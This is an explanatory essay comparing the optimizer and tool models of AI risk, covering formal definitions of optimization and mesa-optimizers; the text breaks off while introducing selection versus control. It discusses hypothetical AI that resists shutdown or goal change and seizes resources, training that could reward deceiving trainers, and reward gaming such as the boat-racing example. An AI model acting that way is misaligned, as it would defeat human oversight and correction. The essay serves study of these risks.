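# Should the optimizer model of AI danger be replaced by a tool model?

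## The two models and what abandoning one would mean

The optimizer model and the tool model are two accounts of what advanced artificial intelligence is, and therefore of how it could cause harm on a very large scale. In the optimizer model, a dangerous AI strongly pursues its own objective, which may differ from ours. In the tool model, AI computes answers or performs bounded tasks while people choose the goals and make the decisions. Many of the best-known arguments that AI could cause human extinction use the optimizer model. According to *Simulators vs Agents*, a series of forum essays from 2025, much of the technology industry thinks of AI as a tool that is safe by default and dangerous only when misused.

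### The optimizer argument

The argument borrows a few terms from decision theory. An objective function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a score, so that one can rank the outcomes. A count of paperclips will do as an example: a world with two million paperclips scores higher than a world with one million, and nothing else about the two worlds matters. Actions usually have uncertain results, so a decision-maker also needs a way to score gambles. The standard way is expected utility, which multiplies the score of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

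$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's score. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that picks the action with the highest total. Suppose such an agent scores outcomes by the number of paperclips and must choose between a guaranteed one million and an even chance of three million or none. It takes the gamble because that yields 1.5 million on average.

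In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use "agent" to mean anything that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. They say agency comes in degrees and increases with a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness, and the range of actions open to it.

The argument then has four premises:

1. Capable AI systems will pursue objectives.
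2. Those objectives will differ from what people want.
3. Strong pursuit of most objectives leads to seizing resources and resisting correction.
4. The systems will be capable enough to succeed.

If all four hold, people lose control of their future to systems that have no use for them.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied the standard illustration in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagines a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has this goal because a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine resists every attempt to change the goal, and it turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The paper contains all four premises. The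 tool model most directly disputes the premise that a general superintelligence could make its own plans and may be better thought of as an autonomous agent than as a "mere tool".

Giving an optimizer a more modest target does not obviously make it safer. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells a version of the thought experiment in which the machine has to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them but can never be fully certain of its count, so it converts the solar system into equipment for counting more accurately.

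The argument may not need a perfect expected utility maximizer, although the paperclip example makes it look as if it does. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) deliberately avoids relying on utility maximization and assumes only systems that pursue objectives by making and carrying out plans, using a model of the world. His version has six premises, and some of the extra ones concern people, such as that there will be strong incentives to build these systems and that somebody will deploy them. Three philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), also ask in their review, *Artificial Intelligence*, why anyone would deploy a system that posed such a risk. They answer that some people will not take the danger seriously, that companies and governments compete, and that a system might appear safe during development and turn dangerous afterwards. The four-premise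 form leaves all this in the background, but it matters here because the tool model is largely a claim about who makes the decisions.

The older explanation of why an AI's objectives might differ from ours starts from the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that a system's level of intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, so a highly intelligent system could still have making paperclips as its only goal. Bales and colleagues discuss a reply from Müller and Cannon, who argue that a richer kind of intelligence includes reflecting on one's goals, and that a system with this ability might not keep an arbitrary one. Bales and colleagues are not persuaded, because many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity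 without reflecting on their goals in this way.

But the thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom adds that it doesn't mean giving a system any goal one likes is easy in practice. Nor does it establish how likely any particular goal is. To conclude that AI will have dangerous goals, and not just that it could, the classic arguments treated an AI's goal as something like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would allow humans to survive. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, objected that real goals will not be random, since human intentions, training materials and technical limits all constrain them. That seems right, and it makes premise 2 depend more on how engineers train AI than on the range of possible minds.

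Two of those methods, text prediction and reinforcement learning, matter most here. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that engineers train to predict how a text continues and then train further, for instance to give answers that human raters like. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task without instructions from the designer on how to do it, a reward signal grades the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that it does better next time. Developers of recent "reasoning" models use this kind of training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

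Bales and colleagues describe two ways training can go wrong. The designer may reward the wrong thing. In a boat-racing video game that awarded points, the trained system steered in circles collecting points and never won the race. Or the reward may be fine, but the system learns behaviour that suits only the training conditions. A system that learned to pick up shields in a game with monsters went on picking them up where there were no monsters. Neither case settles premise 1, since a habit of collecting shields need not come from an objective inside the system. But both show that designers can get behaviour they did not ask for without making a mistake as crude as the one in the paperclip story.

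Premise 3 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to use the same means. Bostrom describes several such means. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it neither fears shutdown nor values its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its goal unchanged, because a successor with a different goal would stop working toward the present one. For example, if a machine expects to make ten million paperclips when left alone and none when switched off, a 10% chance of shutdown reduces its expected output by a million. Any plan that removes the risk while giving up fewer than a million paperclips therefore scores higher than accepting the risk.

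Resources are similarly useful. In an example from Bales and colleagues, a system built to prove theorems could spend money on research assistants or computing power. They note that the thesis covers a wide variety of goals but by no means all; a system whose goal was to do nothing would have little use for money. Premise 3 also claims more than the thesis, since a means can be useful to an agent without being its best option.

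Most versions of the argument support premise 4 with superintelligence. Bales and colleagues mention two other ways AI could gain power. It could become very numerous, since software is easy to copy, or people could hand over control voluntarily, as when a military puts AI in charge of its drones.

### The tool model

The dispute dates from May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a nonprofit that worked on making future AI "Friendly". Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people had repeatedly asked to assess the institute. He explained why he would not recommend it, and one of his main objections was that it neglected the difference between an agent and a tool.

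Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can take the route, change the settings or ignore the advice. The program optimizes, since it searches for the route that scores highest on an objective function, but it doesn't act on the result, and for Karnofsky that makes it a tool. Its traffic estimates may be wrong, but nothing would lead it to trick the driver into taking its route. He thought that nearly all existing software worked this way or easily could, and that the tool should therefore be our default picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

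Karnofsky also complained that the other side had built premise 1 into its definition of AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the critique, includes his example, Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives of AI systems. That paper defines an artificial intelligence as something that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Anyone who starts from that definition assumes premise 1 without arguing for it. The complaint is fair, but it shows only that premise 1 needed an argument, and defenders have since offered several.

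Eric Drexler took the idea further in 2019, arguing that advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable. Karnofsky himself later described, in the Cold Takes blog post *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, how training by trial and error could reward systems for deceiving their trainers. He also called something that aims for the wrong states of the world much more dangerous than something that does accidental damage. This need not conflict with favoring tools, since a person can think tools are safer to build and still fear that the usual training methods will produce something else.

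### Four ways to abandon the optimizer model

That possibility shows why "should we abandon the optimizer model?" is several questions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold a version of the tool view, separate three of them in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. The debate that Karnofsky began adds a fourth question, what kind of system to build. Narayanan and Kapoor accept all three of their own claims, but many people do not.

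Abandoning the optimizer model as a description means denying that present systems strongly pursue objectives of their own. MIRI, the successor to the institute that Karnofsky criticized, can accept much of this and still reject the tool model for future systems. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its case, responds to the remark that systems like ChatGPT do not seem particularly goal-oriented by saying that ChatGPT is also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two facts are connected. MIRI expects AI to look more goal-oriented as it gets better at long tasks, and it considers goal-oriented behaviour very likely in a superintelligence. Someone who gives up the optimizer model as a description also need not adopt the tool model. *Simulators vs Agents* offers a third picture, in which a language model imitates the goals and reasoning of human-like characters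 without the underlying model being goal-directed.

A forecast can fail at any of the four premises, but someone who expects it to fail may still want to plan for the chance that it is right. Carlsmith put the probability that his whole chain of premises would end in catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Both estimates make catastrophe by that date unlikely, but he still called the chance "disturbingly substantive". His position shows how someone can think the optimizer argument's conclusion is probably false and still use the argument to guide research and policy. Because his estimate covers the entire argument, it doesn't show that he doubts premise 1 in particular.

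Whether the optimizer model should keep its place depends on how much harm its precautions could do, as well as how likely it is to be right. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argue that drastic interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to build up society's resilience. Their objection would be much weaker if precautions against optimizers did no harm.

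Someone can also take the forecast seriously and still want a different guide to action. In an AI Frontiers essay, the law professor Peter Salib and a co-author write that language models "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind". They warn that reasoning models may fit the optimizer model better, because their training rewards correct answers more than imitation of people. Yet their main proposal is to give sufficiently capable AI systems the legal right to make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits, so that the systems have reasons to cooperate with people. They think that even human-like and fairly well-aligned systems would compete with us for resources, and that purely technical work on the systems' goals would not solve this problem.

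The last question is what to aim at when building AI. In 2003 Bostrom used the optimizer model partly to recommend a design. He argued that a system with one clearly identified top goal would have no reason to change that goal, so a friendly system could be relied on to stay friendly. He thought this was a good reason to build superintelligence that way. Karnofsky took the opposite view. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome from switching on a system above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that its goal was Friendly.

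Bengio and colleagues now oppose building optimizers but still accept much of the optimizer model as a forecast. They observe that the leading companies are racing to build AI agents, and they think this could produce agents with their own self-preservation goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. One use would be to check the actions that other people's agents propose and block those with too high a probability of harm, which makes sense only if someone builds the agents anyway.

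## Defining optimization by its results

Bostrom's paperclip machine optimizes, and so does Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool. "Optimization" therefore needs a more precise definition before it can help distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. One approach is to define it by what happens to the world when a system is in it, regardless of how the system works. Such a definition would apply equally to a person, a company and an AI whose workings nobody understands.

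### Counting bits

The best-known measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, observes that if we know what a capable agent wants, we can often predict where the world will end up without being able to predict the steps along the way. His measure puts a number on how small a target the agent hit. It needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline, which gives each outcome's probability in the absence of any optimizer. If $x$ is the outcome that came about, then

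$$\text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

where $P$ is the baseline probability. Every extra bit means that the baseline chance of doing this well was half as large.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes, all equally likely, and a machine brings about the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least that good, so chance alone would do as well with probability 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is $2^8$, the machine scores 8 bits. It would score 10 bits for the best outcome and zero for the worst. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because real optimizers produce results much less likely than one in a trillion, a probability that corresponds to only about 40 bits. For example, a trillion random reshufflings of the letters in a book would not produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

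The same machine and result can get a different score if the baseline changes. If the four best outcomes are those with a good harvest, and the weather had already given them a combined probability of one half, the machine gets 1 bit. If the outcomes are equally likely but the preference ordering is reversed, the same result is the fourth worst, 1,021 of the 1,024 outcomes are at least as good, and the machine gets about 0.004 bits. The score therefore depends on the machine and on the baseline and ordering someone has to choose, and different choices can make the same machine count as a strong optimizer or a negligible one.

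Yudkowsky describes the baseline in more than one way. In some places it is a random selection from all possible outcomes, and in others it is what we would expect if no optimization were going on. The summary in a 2012 repost of the essay gives a third version, the probability that the goal would come about without this particular process. These baselines can assign very different probabilities to the same outcome. A random arrangement of the atoms in a field would almost never contain wheat, but a field left unfarmed might well contain some.

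Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) illustrates how much the measured amount of optimization depends on what the observer knows. Space probes land all over a planet hidden by fog, then roll into clusters because the planet has huge craters. Measured against the expectation that a probe stays roughly where it lands, the craters exert a lot of optimization, but someone who already knew about them would have expected the clusters and would find hardly any. For a rocket that brings samples from the planet back to Earth, Altair considers several baselines, such as every position in the space between the two planets, or only the orbits the rocket could reach with its fuel. He concludes that there isn't always an objective way to choose a baseline.

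*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, another forum post from 2023, makes the baseline an explicit part of the definition. A commenter on the post argues that finding the right baseline is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the baseline for the desert should make tacos unlikely. But to set that baseline, we must already know how hard it is to get a taco there, which is close to what we wanted to measure. It is also hard to imagine the world without the optimizer unless we already know which part of the world the optimizer is.

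The same commenter objects that the number leaves out effort. Pressing a button that brings about the best possible world is as easy as pressing one that produces a taco, yet the first press scores vastly more bits. This objection seems less serious for the argument about danger, because people who have lost control of their future are no better off if the machine found it easy.

### The bottle cap and the liver

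A high score does not make something an optimizer in the ordinary sense. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan showed this with two counterexamples in 2018. He was arguing against any definition that says a system optimizes an objective if the objective scores much higher than it would if the system did not exist or acted randomly.

One counterexample is the cap on a water bottle. It keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill sooner or later. If an open bottle had a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping its water, the cap would get about 10 bits for the objective "water inside the bottle". But the cap is a piece of plastic that somebody designed for this purpose, and it would be odd to call it an optimizer.

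Yudkowsky can reply that the bits are only part of his test. He also requires that the system have no better description that leaves out optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. Similarly, "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than "an optimizer of water in bottles". Filan grants that this requirement rules out the cap, but he isn't comfortable with it. He thinks programs that pursue an objective badly, in complicated ways that anyone with the source code could predict, should still count as optimizers.

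Filan's other counterexample is his own liver. Without it he would die and earn no money, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be if the liver were missing or behaved differently. It is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do, given how the rest of his body works, that would raise the balance much further. The liver therefore looks like an excellent optimizer of his bank balance when judged by its results.

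The reply about simpler descriptions works less well here, because a liver is complicated and we can't predict what it will do from a phrase as short as "a rigid object". Filan thinks it is more correct to say that the liver breaks down waste products, makes proteins and helps digestion, even though he considers this a less precise account of its behaviour. It is surely true that the liver keeps the body healthy and that the money follows from the health, but this explanation relies on knowing how the liver affects the bank balance, and a definition by results was supposed to work without such knowledge. Filan concluded that a good definition has to refer to the system's internal workings.

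### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), Alex Flint considers the machine and its surroundings as a whole system instead of asking which thing optimizes which. An optimizing system, in his sense, tends to move from anywhere in a large set of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. He calls the set of starting states the basin of attraction.

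Flint acknowledges that mathematicians already study such systems as dynamical systems with attractors. The clause about disturbances follows from the rest as long as the disturbance leaves the system inside the basin, because the system reaches the target from everywhere in the basin. But recovery from disturbance is what makes the idea relevant to AI, because an attempt to switch an AI off is also a disturbance.

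His opening example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. The program keeps a current estimate $x$ and tries to make the error $(x^2-2)^2$ as small as possible by taking small steps downhill:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.001 \cdot 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

Flint starts the estimate at 1. The next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates gradually rise towards 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the estimates gradually fall back towards 1.414. Most software doesn't recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable while a web server is using it, the server will probably crash or send the wrong page.

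Flint is wrong to say that the starting estimate can be any number. From −1, the next estimate is −1.004, and the program settles at minus the square root of two, where the error is also zero. At exactly zero the slope is zero, so the program stops and reports zero. From 100, the step is so big that the estimate jumps to about −3,900, then to about 237 million, and soon the computer cannot store it. Starting estimates between 0.001 and 15 all work. These failures don't contradict the definition, since Flint accepts that every basin has an edge. But the edge can be much closer than a system's designer believes, even when the system is a few lines of code.

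Flint compares optimizing systems on three measures:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car copes if something shifts it along the road, but probably not if something alters the wrong part of its computer's memory.
- **Duality** is how clearly one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. With a robot that moves a vase, the separation is easy.
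- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change would give an equally effective system with a different target. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory sends the vase somewhere else.

A ball in a valley qualifies as an optimizing system, though a weak one. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and a push only delays it, but a barrier would stop it for good. No microscopic change will make it roll somewhere else. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system recover from more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. A change to a single bit of memory may disable the robot, and a change of sign in its code may make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree.

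A tree withstands disturbance much better than the ball. If someone cuts off a branch or moves some of the soil, it keeps growing towards its full size, and if it is cut down at the base, it may sprout a new trunk. Yet the tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Even the DNA is not a separate optimizer, because it does nothing without the cells around it, and each cell has its own copy. The tree is also harder to retarget than the robot, since changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

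Flint's clearest human case is a team of builders in a closed chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to build a house. If someone sneaks in at night and knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again the next day. A more violent disturbance, such as one that kills the builders, ends the process. The builders are obviously distinct from the bricks, and the same team would presumably build a different house if given a new blueprint.

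By contrast, Flint says that a system that finds faces in photographs with a feed-forward neural network is not an optimizing system, though he doesn't explain why. The reason is probably that the calculation passes through the network once and stops. If someone corrupts a value halfway through, the answer may still come out right, but the later layers have no mechanism for correcting the value. An AI system can therefore be useful and arguably intelligent without optimizing anything when it runs.

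The definition correctly excludes the bottle cap. The starting states and the end states are both the states with the water inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin. If one molecule of water ends up outside the bottle, nothing brings it back. Flint's treatment of the liver is more radical. He agrees that a person trying to earn money forms an optimizing system together with the surrounding economy, and that this system needs the liver. But he thinks the question of whether the liver is "the optimizer" has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

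This gets rid of the counterexample, but it makes the definition less useful to anyone who wants to know whether an AI is dangerous. A driver with Google Maps is an optimizing system too. If the driver takes a wrong turn, the program works out a new route, the driver follows it, and the car still arrives. So the definition doesn't separate the optimizer model from the tool model. The difference between them is closer to retargetability, and in particular to who can change the system's goal. The driver can type in a new address, or ignore the program and go home, whereas Bostrom's machine resists every attempt to change its goal.

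Flint treats optimizing systems as a broader class than goal-directed agents but a narrower one than Drexler's AI services, which each deliver a bounded kind of result. His example of an optimizing system that isn't an agent is a tree, which isn't an AI system either. The square-root program is a better candidate, but it poses almost no danger. His examples leave open whether a powerful AI could be an optimizing system without being an agent.

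### How small is a small target?

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but he doesn't say how to measure the size of a set of states. If there are finitely many states, we can count them, but the count depends on how we describe the system. For example, a program that only sets a variable to zero, over and over, reduces 256 possible values to one if the variable has 8 bits, and about 18 billion billion to one if it has 64. Lengthening the variable therefore seems to make the program a vastly stronger optimizer, although it still does the same trivial thing.

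Without a measure, it is also unclear whether disorder counts as a target. Everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays into a uniform gas, almost regardless of how it started and what happened on the way, which sounds like a very robust optimizing system. Flint argues that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to uniform gas, so the target fills almost the entire basin. The same reasoning seems to apply to death, since there are far more ways for an animal's atoms to form something dead than something living.

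Narrower end states are a bigger problem for the definition. One critic gives the example of an animal starving in a place with no food, which ends up with almost no body fat whatever it weighed at first. By Flint's definition this looks like a system that optimizes for thinness, although everything the animal does is an attempt to eat. Flint accepts some cases like this. When a reader asked about a black hole in the middle of a galaxy, he agreed that the galaxy would count as a system optimizing for a bigger black hole, and said his definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency.

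Counting the arrangements of atoms can also exclude cases that Flint presumably wants to include. When a mushroom grows from spores in a sealed box of soil, the total disorder in the box increases, meaning that more microscopic arrangements amount to "a mushroom, used-up soil and some heat" than to "fresh soil with spores". The target is then larger than the set of states the box started in, so the mushroom fails a test that the tree was supposed to pass.

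Yudkowsky had already described a way around this. In his example, a switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and we don't know which way it is set. We can force it into the right position, but the laws of physics require us to release a little disorder somewhere else, for instance as a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. Total disorder hasn't gone down, only moved from something we care about to something we don't. On this view, the mushroom is a small target because we care about mushrooms and not about the exact motion of warm air molecules. I think this explains why we find the mushroom remarkable, but it brings back the preference ordering that Flint's definition had avoided.

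Someone also has to draw the line between the system and its disturbances. Flint says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. But a satellite low enough for the atmosphere to slow it down will end up as wreckage on the ground from a wide range of orbits. If wreckage is the target, air resistance is the part of the system that brings the satellite there. If the satellite has thrusters that hold its orbit, the intended orbit becomes the target and air resistance becomes the disturbance.

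Some goals have no target set. For example, a person who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster at any speed. Replacing the target set with a ranking of states would cover this goal, as well as the goal of increasing a bank balance without limit. But Flint worried that some ranking would then fit almost any system, since we can always rank highest whatever state the system enters next.

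Programs that solve a problem in one step raise a different objection. To minimize $x^2 - 6x + 5$, a program can take the derivative, set $2x - 6$ equal to zero and get $x = 3$. This program clearly solves an optimization problem, but it isn't Flint's kind of system, because it never holds an estimate that moves towards the answer and could recover if disturbed. Counting the physical states the computer passes through before it displays a 3 would make the program fit, but then any program that reliably prints the same thing would qualify too.

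Flint's definition excludes an AI that works out a plan in one step. How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. Such an AI would not resist anything until it, or somebody else, began to carry out the plan, so the definition is right to exclude it if the worry is a system that overcomes our attempts to stop it. But the definition should include it if the worry is that people will follow an excellent plan for a terrible outcome.

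### Attempts at repair

Dovetail is a research group in agent foundations, the attempt to give ideas such as "agent" and "goal" a mathematical basis. Its undated wiki page *Defining optimization* states that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, even though people tend to feel they know one when they see it. Dovetail's *Optimization* defines an optimizing system as one whose states move up a given ordering over time.

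This definition requires very little, and a companion page, *Order-theoretic optimization*, warns readers not to assume that anything inside the system has preferences. With an ordering alone, one can say how far up the system moved and how long it took. With a probability for each state as well, one can measure the climb in bits. Dovetail reserves the word "power" for bits per unit of time, as physicists use it for energy per unit of time, whereas Yudkowsky used it for the bits themselves. It makes sense to ask about robustness or retargetability only if one can locate the optimizing in a particular region. This is an improvement because it shows which assumption each measure needs.

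Most of the hard cases remain. Any history climbs some ordering of states, because the states can be ranked by when they occur. Dovetail doesn't regard this as a serious threat, but says that a good definition has to clear it up. It accepts balls in valleys as optimizers and suggests that the more interesting optimizers are agents. Its list of difficult cases still includes the bottle cap, along with ergodic systems, which spread out over their possible states given enough time. Optimization in an ergodic system can only be temporary, so even a correct definition may have to apply to a stretch of time rather than to the system itself.

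Altair's draft uses the same two ingredients, an ordering and a prior probability. Suppose we toss three coins and rank the results by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, because one result in eight is that good. Two heads score 1 bit, because half of the results have at least two. One head scores 0.19 bits. In a second draft, *The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair proposes a "counterfactual" measure for systems that would have moved up the ordering anyway. This would separate the robot's contribution from gravity's effect on the ball, but only if we know what the ball would have done without the robot, so we again have to choose a baseline.

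Other repairs try to include how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by the number of bits it is expected to produce. If three outcomes are equally likely at baseline and have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, an action that guarantees the 9 scores 0.58 bits. An action with an even chance of 10 or 0 scores 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is only 5. A system that maximized expected bits would therefore choose the gamble over the guaranteed 9, unlike an expected utility maximizer.

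One fix discussed in the post is to calculate the share of the baseline's expected utility, measured from the worst outcome upwards, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. In the example, the best outcome then scores 0.93 bits. But adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises that score to 1.58 bits, though nothing about the machine or the world has changed.

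The post also examines a proposal by John Wentworth that converts utilities into probabilities, so that a gain in expected utility becomes a gain in bits. But units of utility are arbitrary. Utilities of 0, 18 and 20 express the same preferences as 0, 9 and 10, yet they double the number of bits. The post ends with the search for a measure of optimization still under way.

Altair suggests in the discussion that this may be the wrong thing to search for. In his view, optimization needs only an ordering, while agents need numerical utilities because they have to choose between gambles. Natural selection never has to decide whether a 70% chance of one result is worth a 30% chance of another. If he is right, a measure of optimization doesn't need utilities, and a high score would not show that a system is the expected utility maximizer of the classic argument, or that it has an objective of its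 own in the sense that premise 1 requires.

More recently, Lukas Barth's talk *Compositional Optimization* (2025) presented a preliminary framework for combining certain classes of optimizing systems, part of ongoing work with David Spivak. The framework uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. A mature theory of this type might help explain the case of the driver and the route finder, where the program supplies the search, the driver supplies the destination, and both are needed to get the car there.

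## Defining an optimizer by its workings or by its best description

Filan wanted a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives one. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Google Maps is therefore an optimizer, but a bottle cap isn't, because its designer did all the searching.

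### Optimizers that nobody programmed

Training a neural network is itself a search, which adjusts the numbers inside the network step by step in whatever direction improves its score. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer and its scoring rule the base objective. If the trained network runs a search of its own, they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and the rule it uses to score its options the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever rule training happened to produce that worked.

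Suppose engineers train a network to walk through mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and all the doors in the training mazes are red. A network that searches for routes to doors would earn the same rewards as one that searches for routes to red things. They would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, where the second network would skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door.

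This example shows why the definition refers to mechanism. A system that computes its actions from an objective should keep pursuing it in new situations, so we can predict more from its internal objective than from its past behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioural objective" for the objective a system appears to pursue. They point out that even a brick has one, which is to behave exactly like a brick, and that knowing this is useless. But they admit in a footnote that they are assuming search is what gives a system a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

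They also explain why training might produce a mesa-optimizer. Suppose a training procedure can supply $P$ bits of optimization in total and has to prepare a network for $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own strategy. It can spend everything on ready-made responses. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search procedure into the network, which then contributes $x$ bits in every situation. Each situation gets

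$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

For example, suppose 1,000 bits are available, and a search procedure takes 500 of them to build and adds 5 bits in each kind of situation. With ten kinds of situation, ready-made responses alone give each kind 100 bits, while building the search procedure gives each only 55. With a thousand kinds, ready-made responses alone give each kind 1 bit, while building the search procedure gives each 5.5. Search therefore becomes more worthwhile as the environment becomes more varied.

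Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. Other pressures should favour ready-made responses instead. A network that has to answer quickly has little time to search, and narrow tasks should also favour such responses. The paper mentions Drexler's AI services as a possible way to make mesa-optimizers less likely. The best chess programs in 2019 used a hand-written search, and the paper predicts that a network that learned to play well without one would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

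### People, keys and red craters

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their main illustration. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced brains that pursue other things, so people sometimes decide not to have children. Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, objects that humans don't fit the definition. In his view, a person making a decision usually considers three or four options at most, after habit and intuition have excluded most of the others. He also sees little reason to believe that the brain evaluates even these few options with an explicit objective function.

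One reply to Barnett is that a system could be dangerous even if it searched only occasionally. It compares three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol would walk out if she found a door open, but spends her days reading and talking to people. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for one. A psychologist would say that Bob resembles Carol, but the prison's architect should treat him like Alice, since he too will look for a plan that defeats every layer of security at once. The reply seems right about search, and people do sometimes sit down and plan. It doesn't answer the other half of Barnett's objection, because nobody has found the explicit scoring rule that Bob's brain is supposed to contain.

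Barnett's other example is a small network in a maze that contains keys and chests. The network gets a reward for every chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. If keys are scarce during training, heading for the nearest key is a good way to earn rewards, and a simple network can learn to do this without any search, by following the wall until a key comes into view and then moving towards it. If the network is later put in a maze with plenty of keys and few chests, it may go on collecting keys it can't use. The theory of mesa-optimizers was supposed to explain this kind of failure, in which a network competently does the wrong thing, but this network isn't a mesa-optimizer.

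Machine learning researchers have since studied such failures without requiring that the system perform search. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) formally distinguishes a system that keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal from one that loses those abilities.

In a follow-up, *Malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett describes a lunar lander that was trained on red landing pads. It follows three rules, one each for red ground to the left, to the right and directly below. If the real pad is blue and a crater is red, it steers skillfully into the crater. Barnett argues that a much more capable system could have the same structure, with rules that call powerful subroutines for proving theorems or planning journeys. Some of those subroutines would search, but the mistake would come from the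 rules for when to use them.

Hubinger replied that this is still optimization, with an objective that changes with the situation. He also thought, though he was uncertain, that a system would need optimization to have abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that one can describe anything this way. A calculator could count as maximizing the probability of displaying whatever its code makes it display, but that description adds no information beyond the code. The disagreement matters in practice because one hope for making AI safe is to find a network's objective by examining its insides. If the network consists of thousands of rules like the lander's, there may be no single objective to find.

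One of the paper's co-authors, commenting on Barnett's earlier post, was willing to drop the claim that the strict definition of an optimizer describes agents well, but wanted to keep a weaker claim that the goals a system ends up with generally differ from the standard by which training selected it. Premise 2 of the argument for danger requires only the weaker claim, since an AI's objectives could differ from what people want whether or not it contains a written-out objective function.

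### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that people use the word "optimizer" for two rather different kinds of process, selection and control. His standard example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that constructs a candidate solution, gets a score for it and tries again, often many thousands of times. Even a terrible candidate wastes nothing but computing time, because only the final choice matters. His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It gets a single flight, and every course correction changes where it can go afterwards.

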